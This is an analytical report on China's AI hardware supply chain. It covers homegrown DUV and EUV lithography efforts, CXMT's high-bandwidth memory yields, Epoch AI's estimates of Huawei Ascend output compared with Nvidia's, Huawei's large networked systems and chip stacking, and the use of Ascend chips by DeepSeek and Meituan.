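In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which has absorbed engineers from the state toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines a year, while Aishengna plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Many critical parts for its machines come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back output.

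SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first machines for testing. The design can reportedly print 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Tom's Hardware is more doubtful in another article, which compares Yuliangsheng's machine with an ASML model from 2008 that would need a redesign to get below 10 nm. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed or its alignment accuracy, and multi-patterning depends heavily on alignment.

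Forecasts for these machines differ partly because they concern different milestones. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years. AI Futures Project expects large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese machines, a much harder milestone, in the mid-2030s. It compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship a machine suited to 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 to start commercial 7 nm production, so at the same pace China would reach 7 nm production on its own machines between 2033 and 2036. AI Futures Project already assumed that Yuliangsheng might begin mass production in 2027, so five test machines in 2026 don't give it a strong reason to change its forecast.

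China could move faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches worked, it can hire former ASML staff, and the state will pay for work that has no early customers. But its parts suppliers have less experience, and chipmakers prefer ASML machines when they can get them because the yields are higher. Domestic firms also have less than 1% of China's market for the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines need, so a chipmaker using a Chinese machine could still depend on Japanese chemicals.

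### China's attempts to build an EUV machine

ASML's EUV machines fire lasers at droplets of tin to make a plasma that gives off EUV light, then direct the light with extremely precise mirrors. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where it fills nearly a whole factory floor. The builders included former ASML engineers who worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype can generate EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it, and later accounts up to September 2026 don't mention one.

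The Chinese light sources with published power figures are still too weak. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines deliver about 600. At 15 watts, each exposure would take about 40 times as long as on an ASML machine. Langdao Silex says that 90% of its parts are Chinese and that it could reach mass production in three to five years.

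Korean specialists doubt that. Jo (2026) interviewed Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He says China announced an advanced DUV machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that China has also struggled to match the mirrors that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

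| Who | Milestone for Chinese EUV | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| UBS | Development of EUV machines | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |

These dates are compatible because commercial production can come years after a first working chip. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019. Even if the Shenzhen machine makes a working chip in 2028, SMIC will probably depend on DUV for its AI chips well into the 2030s.

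## Memory supply and the number of chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that Chinese factories can supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 240,000 of them. The rest will use a slower kind of memory that China makes in large quantities, or foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 export controls or smuggled in afterwards. The stockpile should run out during 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend largely on how quickly Chinese memory makers learn to build HBM.

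### How memory makers build an HBM stack

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM. The maker etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafers down to a few tens of microns, cuts them into dies, and stacks 8 or 12 dies with tiny solder bumps between them.

Thin dies crack and warp, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of surviving, a stack of 8 works 66% of the time and a stack of 12 only 54%. The dies are also harder to make than ordinary DRAM because they are larger and must meet stricter requirements.

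Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate how much output CXMT, China's leading memory maker, loses in making dies and in stacking them. Their report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assumes that 35% of CXMT's dies are good enough to stack and that 70% of the stacks then work, so about 25% of the potential output is usable. They call stacking the major obstacle, but by their estimates CXMT loses more output before stacking begins. Tom's Hardware, in *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, considers assembling a stack easier than making modern DRAM dies.

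### Why Huawei makes a chip with slower memory

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt together, so it can read the model's parameters from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens (small pieces of text). In the second, called decode, the chip has to reread the parameters for every token of the answer, along with a growing store of intermediate results from the conversation.

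Take a model with 80 billion parameters that fill 80 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 TB per second, so one pass through the parameters takes 20 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second. The 950PR reads only 1.6 TB per second, which takes 50 milliseconds and limits the user to 20 tokens. (A chip can serve many users in one pass, but it still has to read each user's intermediate results separately.)

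Slow memory matters much less when a chip is processing the prompt. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs about 320 trillion operations, at two per parameter per token. Either chip would take about 320 milliseconds to do this arithmetic at its full 8-bit speed, so calculating would take even the 950PR far longer than reading the parameters.

Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the DRAM found in phones and laptops. When the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026, CXMT could already make enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips but made very little HBM. A purported photograph of the chip also shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth, so the design is useful even without an HBM shortage.

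A year earlier, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Dividing the work between two chips avoids part of that problem, but Huawei still needs HBM for the chips that generate the answers.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China acquired from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western designers of AI chips, and Chinese customers bought it and passed it on to Huawei. The American controls of 2 December 2024 didn't require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates.

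Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Each stack holds 16 GB, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, which would give it about 166 million GB. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei built roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Those chips contain 97 million GB, but Huawei would have used about 122 million GB to make them if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses.

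Because Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, it kept enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000. Huawei can't use this older memory in the 950DT, which needs faster and larger stacks, so Epoch AI expects Huawei to put all of it into 910Cs in 2026.

The leftover depends heavily on the share of stacks Huawei is assumed to have received. If that share was 70% instead of 80%, the stockpile would have supported only about 150,000 more chips, rather than 280,000. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out even sooner, by the end of 2025.

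### How Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output

Epoch AI's model, published in September 2026, treats memory as the limit on production. For chips with Chinese HBM, the calculation is roughly:

Usable HBM = memory wafers × gigabytes per wafer × yield

Huawei's compute = usable HBM × Huawei's share ÷ gigabytes per chip × compute per chip

The wafer numbers come from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to increase production from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei.

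Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started by the end of July, when CXMT was still producing well below its year-end rate. Together, this delay and the gradual increase in CXMT's production during the year cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

That leaves enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 160,000 of the 144 GB version that Huawei also lists. The larger version probably needs stacks of 12 dies, and CXMT is more likely to manage stacks of 8.

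Epoch AI then adds the chips that use other kinds of memory. The compute column below follows from Epoch's totals, since each 950 has about half the rated speed of an H100 and the 910Cs make up the rest.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
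| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

A 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e, more than a 950, partly because its logic dies are much larger. Chips with foreign memory therefore make up about a third of Huawei's units but more than 40% of its compute. Huawei will have to replace that compute when its stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

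Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined 23 million H100e. Huawei's chips will total 0.88 million H100e, or 3.8% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The gap is this large even though Huawei will nearly double its production from 800,000 chips in 2025.

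Other chip estimates are similar or lower. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects all Chinese vendors together to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, and expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, described a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies, or 800,000 chips if each chip uses two.

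### Chinese HBM in late 2026

CXMT developed its first HBM samples with the packaging company Tongfu, as Potkin and Baptista reported in *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*. By August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type Nvidia used in its Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon were testing HBM3E from CXMT, which planned to expand production in 2027.

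Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year, at a higher price than comparable foreign memory. SemiAnalysis had expected a yield of about 25% for HBM3, which is easier to make, and less for HBM3E, so CXMT may be slightly ahead of that forecast. Matching SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers.

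Huawei says the 950DT uses its own brand of HBM, called HiZQ 2.0. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. CXMT is a plausible source, since Wang and colleagues expected it to develop custom HBM with Huawei. But if no Chinese factory had reached volume production by late November, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026, because the memory for those chips should have been in production by July.

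CXMT also has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and during the current shortage ordinary DRAM earns higher margins. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. At the end of 2025 it used only about 2% of its wafers for HBM, and its prospectus for a stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise the share to about 20% by the end of 2028.

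CXMT can probably improve its memory without EUV machines, at least for the next generation. Wang and colleagues note that Micron made a comparable generation of DRAM without EUV. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, and in 2025 it could still buy leading Japanese tools for making the vertical wires in HBM. The HBM shortage therefore looks more temporary than China's lack of EUV.

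### Why more memory won't close the gap by 2028

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it. Because Epoch AI counts only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, its estimate of the gap in 2026 is much larger than the 26-fold gap in total output.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
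|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | About 200× | About 100× |

Nvidia's two advantages multiply, so its lead in compute falls from about 197 times (73 × 2.7) to 99 times (11 × 9). Relative to Nvidia, Huawei improves almost sevenfold in memory but only twofold in compute. By 2028 Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

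Compute per gigabyte changes so much because Nvidia plans to move most of its production to a faster chip, the Rubin Ultra. Nvidia first planned to give the chip 1 TB of memory but has considered as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC to use the same total amount of memory.

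China's position looks better when measured by memory bandwidth, which is a more useful measure than compute for chips used mainly to generate answers. Nvidia's lead in total bandwidth over the chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM shrinks from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028. Huawei would then have about 3% of Nvidia's bandwidth, compared with 1% of its compute.

These forecasts are uncertain, especially for 2028. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei had released its 2028 chips, and the estimates of smuggled memory rest partly on unusual revenue at two of Samsung's distributors. Still, throughout Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

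Epoch AI also works out an optimistic case in which, by the end of 2030, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation is rough because it assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, but it suggests that Huawei's production could grow very quickly after 2028 and still be well behind Nvidia's.

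### Does China run out of memory or processors first?

Epoch AI's model depends on memory being scarcer than processors. If SMIC can't supply enough logic dies, or packaging companies can't assemble enough chips, the model's figures for Huawei's output from Chinese HBM are upper limits.

SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case that memory limits how many chips China can make. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies a month. They also noted that, during trade talks, China had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography or access to TSMC. This suggests that memory is the limit, though Beijing may have asked only for what it thought it could get. Epoch AI agrees that memory is the bottleneck, but it takes its wafer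 forecasts from SemiAnalysis, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

Liang and Li, writing for DIGITIMES, instead emphasise that 15 Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity. TrendForce estimates in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that yields on SMIC's newer processes are only around 20%, which pushes many designers onto the older N+2 process. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubts that the N+3 process is viable for large data-centre chips.

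Low yield alone wouldn't stop Huawei from making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate if it had priority at SMIC's factories. Even at a 20% yield, each wafer would provide enough dies for 14 of the chips, so Huawei would need about 76,000 wafers, or less than four months of production at 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei could still run short if SMIC used much of that capacity for phone chips and other customers.

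JP Morgan is much more pessimistic than SemiAnalysis about how many dies Huawei can get. It forecast in 2025 that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which is about 2.5 million dies, or roughly four times JP Morgan's figure. This difference explains most of the disagreement about the bottleneck.

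JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 counts dies of 700 mm², so it amounts to 560 to 595 million mm² of silicon. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 856 million mm². If JP Morgan is right, Huawei would have only about two thirds of the silicon it needs for them, even if it made all its 910Cs from leftover TSMC dies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because its switch to smaller dies should give it more working silicon from each wafer.

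The bottleneck may also differ between companies. Huawei has its own plants under construction and close ties to SMIC, so memory could limit its output, while a shortage of wafers could limit smaller designers. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, it would need both more of SMIC's capacity and enough HBM. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained.

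Recent reports suggest that memory is the tighter limit. Reuters' sources said in October that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output, and that HBM bought through unofficial channels could cost several times the usual price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. SMIC's forecast that the AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026) doesn't show whether memory is the tighter limit.

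The 950PR offers a good test of whether memory is the limit, because it doesn't need HBM. If Huawei sells all it can make but falls well short of 750,000, the likely cause is a shortage of logic dies or packaging. Unused parts would be even better evidence. Memory is the limit if finished logic dies are piling up, but something else is if HBM is going unused. Huawei doesn't publish its inventories, but its output in 2027 should help settle the question. If production of the 950DT rises in step with CXMT's supply of HBM, memory was limiting it.

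## Making up for weak chips with large systems and software

Huawei can't yet get denser processors from SMIC or enough fast memory from CXMT, so it links thousands of its weaker chips into one machine. Its rotating chairman Eric Xu said in a 2025 keynote published by Huawei that the aim was to meet China's demand for compute with the process nodes available to it. Linking lets the chips share jobs too big for any one of them, though it doesn't add to the total compute Huawei produces. So far this works better for serving models than for training them.

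### How Huawei's systems compare with Nvidia's rack

The largest models don't fit on one chip. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,600 GB, so it needs at least 12 Ascend 950DTs with 144 GB each. Those chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, and they sit idle while they wait. Designers therefore use a very fast network to connect the chips within a group, called a scale-up domain, and a slower one to link the groups.

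Nvidia's standard domain is a rack of 72 chips, the NVL72. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is planned to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. It fills 128 racks and covers 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Epoch AI compares their networks:

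| System | Chips | Data each chip can send per second | Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB | No |

Huawei's CloudMatrix is rated at about 300 H100e and a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s at roughly 180, so the CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the compute with more than five times as many chips. A full SuperPoD would have 17 times the rack's 4-bit speed with 114 times as many chips.

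Huawei's progress with the newer system is hard to judge. In September 2026 it said that Ascend 950 "supernodes" were in commercial use and that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C version, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). On the same day, Xu told journalists that SuperPoDs with the 950DT, the training version, were still being tested. Huawei (2026) expected to supply them in volume from the end of the year or early 2027.

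### Why a very large network needs a hierarchy

If each network switch has 64 ports, up to 64 chips can plug into the same switches, and each message passes through only one switch. Connecting more chips requires a second layer of switches. To keep messages from queuing, each lower switch then needs as many links to the upper layer as it has to chips, which leaves only 32 of its ports for chips. Two layers can therefore connect at most 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. Connecting 8,192 chips requires three layers and five switch ports per chip, compared with one port per chip in a single layer. Many of the extra links run between racks and need optical modules, which use more power and fail more often than short copper cables.

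Huawei avoids much of this cost by providing less network capacity between distant chips. The SuperPoD groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in total. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while messages between pods share links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that the advertised 1 TB per second is what each chip can send into the network, which may be much more than a distant chip receives. Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data that can cross between two halves of the system at once. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how well the SuperPoD would run a job that uses all 8,192 chips.

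Nvidia's network has a hierarchy too, but each chip's bandwidth drops at the edge of the rack, from 900 GB to 100 GB per second. In the Chinese transcript of his session with journalists, Xu argues that nobody can turn a million processors into one computer with such slow links between racks, and says Huawei's links reach up to 800 GB per second. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, adds that switching between Nvidia's two network protocols takes microseconds, while Huawei's single protocol, UnifiedBus, needs about 150 nanoseconds. These are Huawei's figures, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei's current systems still use separate networks for some kinds of traffic.

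Google's TPUv7 system provides some evidence that a big, uneven network can work. It connects 9,216 chips in a grid-like arrangement in which communication also depends on where the chips sit. But Google's chips are much faster than Huawei's, and Google has had years to adapt its software to this design.

### Which workloads suit it best

A SuperPoD works well when the software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain hundreds of small sub-networks and send each token through only a few. The operator can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds fewer of them and has more memory left for users' conversations. The experts exchange frequent but very small messages, so how many messages a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Epoch AI thinks this traffic pattern could suit the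 SuperPoD if Huawei's software keeps the traffic local.

Serving a model to users also divides into independent jobs, because separate copies of the model can answer different users without communicating. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well.

Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, is much harder. The chips work on different parts of the same batch and must combine their results before the next step, so one slow chip or congested link can hold up thousands of chips. A system with more chips also has more parts that can fail.

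### The faster roadmap of September 2026

Huawei plans to improve its chips and networks together. It has moved the 960DT chip up by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and TechNode reported that the 960PR would follow in the third quarter. Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what Huawei had led people to expect. HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) still lists the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029.

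The launch dates are a poor guide to how many chips customers will get. The 960DT is due in the same quarter that its predecessor may only just be reaching volume supply. Xu told journalists that the use of Ascend chips for training would depend less on persuading developers than on how many chips Huawei could supply. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, also noted that Huawei had admitted it couldn't meet demand.

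Huawei has also shown a 960 system with 4,096 chips and a rated 8-bit speed of about 4,000 H100e. It uses near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light about 5 cm from the processor. Huawei says 5,500 of these optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. If the system achieves this saving in use, it would reduce the extra power needed to link so many chips.

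### Packaging more silicon together

The other way to build a stronger system is to put more silicon in each package, where connections are shorter and faster than those in any network. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience assembling and packaging chips, so Huawei is better placed in packaging than in lithography.

Larger packages waste more when they fail, because one assembly error can ruin every good die and memory stack inside. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages, and TSMC plans to expand its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Huawei therefore has to improve its packaging quickly just to keep its gap with Nvidia from widening.

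### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies on top of each other. This method splits a circuit between two layers and joins them by hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads directly together. The two halves of the circuit need very many connections to work as one, and the solder bumps used in high-bandwidth memory are too large and too far apart to provide them.

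Stacking fits more transistors above the same area of the package. It also shortens some wires, because a signal can travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the die, which saves energy and may let the chip run faster. Huawei eventually wants to stack memory on logic as well. Today's dies exchange data with memory through their edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. Memory bonded to the face of the die could exchange data across the whole area.

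The first product is a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 7 September 2026. It has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous generation, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils high-performance chip for first time in 6 years* (2026). At comparable performance, the main processor cores use 41% less power and the graphics unit 58% less. These are Huawei's own measurements, relayed by state media. Huawei probably counts transistors differently, because 155 million is well above the 113 million usually given for SMIC's N+3 process. The 54% increase is therefore more informative than either total. It suggests that Huawei has folded only about half of the chip, since two complete layers would double the density.

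LogicFolding helps Huawei build stronger chips but doesn't give it many more transistors in total, because a chip with two full layers needs about twice as much processed wafer as a flat chip with the same footprint. If SMIC's wafers are scarce, each folded Ascend could mean one fewer flat Ascend.

### Why folded AI chips are still years away

Yield is a much bigger problem for an AI chip than for a phone chip because its dies are larger. If 70% of phone dies work, and the factory bonds whole wafers before it can discard the bad dies, then 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of two-layer stacks have two good dies. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 950, would work, and only 12% of two-layer stacks would have two good dies. With 800 mm² dies, between 1% and 2% of stacks would. Bonding errors would lower all of these stack yields. The factory could get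 more working stacks by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would then have to align them one at a time.

Heat is the other big problem. In a stack, heat from one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler, and the power supply has to reach both layers. This is harder with an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts, than with a phone chip, which draws perhaps 10. Huawei plans to practise on several more generations of phone chips before it folds an Ascend in 2030.

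Export controls leave this route fairly open. They don't cover most of the machines for aligning and bonding wafers, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the controls cover machines that fill the vertical wires through the silicon, which Huawei would need in greater numbers to stack three or more layers.

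Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 by folding its chips, which means stacking layers of logic. The transistors would still be 5 nm-class, so they would use more energy and cost more than real 1.4 nm ones. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, reportedly using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as that year's unstacked Ascend chips from Huawei. Folding may keep Huawei from falling much further behind after 2030, but Nvidia will probably use the technique first and with a more advanced process.

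### Why software decides how much speed a chip delivers

A chip reaches its rated speed only while all its arithmetic units are busy. Software determines how a model is divided among chips, when data is fetched, and whether the chips can calculate while messages are still travelling between them. SemiAnalysis ran two leading serving programs on the same type of Nvidia rack, serving each user at the same speed. One produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228, almost five times as many and a larger difference than most new chip generations provide.

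Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, includes a programming model, tools that translate code for the chip, and libraries of fast routines for common operations. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and says it makes Ascend chips difficult to work with.

Earlier Ascend chips were hard to program partly because they applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, so programmers had to arrange their data to suit the blocks. CUDA lets programmers write code for a single thread of work, and the chip runs many threads together. The Ascend 950 also supports this style, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia chips. Huawei (2026) has also made all of CANN open source and supports tools such as PyTorch, which most researchers use to build models.

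CANN could improve quickly if enough leading developers use it. CUDA benefited from a feedback loop in which AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits, Nvidia fixed the weak points they found, and the better software attracted more developers. Chinese companies have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei because they can't easily buy more Nvidia chips. Many also publish their model designs, which helps Huawei plan its next chips. Huawei's loop is still weak because these companies prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it, especially for important training runs.

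### What DeepSeek has done with Ascend chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading model developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek's next attempt went better, at least for serving. It released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean pre-training or one of the less compute-intensive stages after it, and neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its newer V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

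A leak in July 2026 gave a rough idea of the scale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, and that they were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested that ratio of four to one with a model of both systems:

| Measure | Nvidia GB300's advantage over one Ascend 950DT |
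|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2× |
| Rated arithmetic in the same number format | About 5× |
| Serving, estimated | 2.9× to 3.3× |
| Training, estimated | 8× to 10× |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for serving models, though it slightly understates the performance of Huawei's chips. For training, 16,000 Ascend chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips. Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's in memory, which matters more for serving than for training.

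Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek's paying customers use perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could therefore plausibly carry most of that traffic, although the demand figure leaves out DeepSeek's free chat service. All these numbers are calculated, since nobody outside the company has measured its systems.

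### Meituan's training run

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made the strongest claim for training on domestic chips. It said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. It also said that errors never forced it to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during training.

LongCat takes much less compute than its size suggests. It is a mixture of experts and uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Meituan used at least 35 trillion tokens, which gives

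6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

If every parameter had been active, the run would have needed about 33 times as much.

Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B, with 64 GB, or something similar. Cunningham assumes that the cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time and that the chips reached 30% of their rated speed while training, the figure Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. On those assumptions, the cluster delivered 12% to 23% of its rated speed overall, and the run took around a month.

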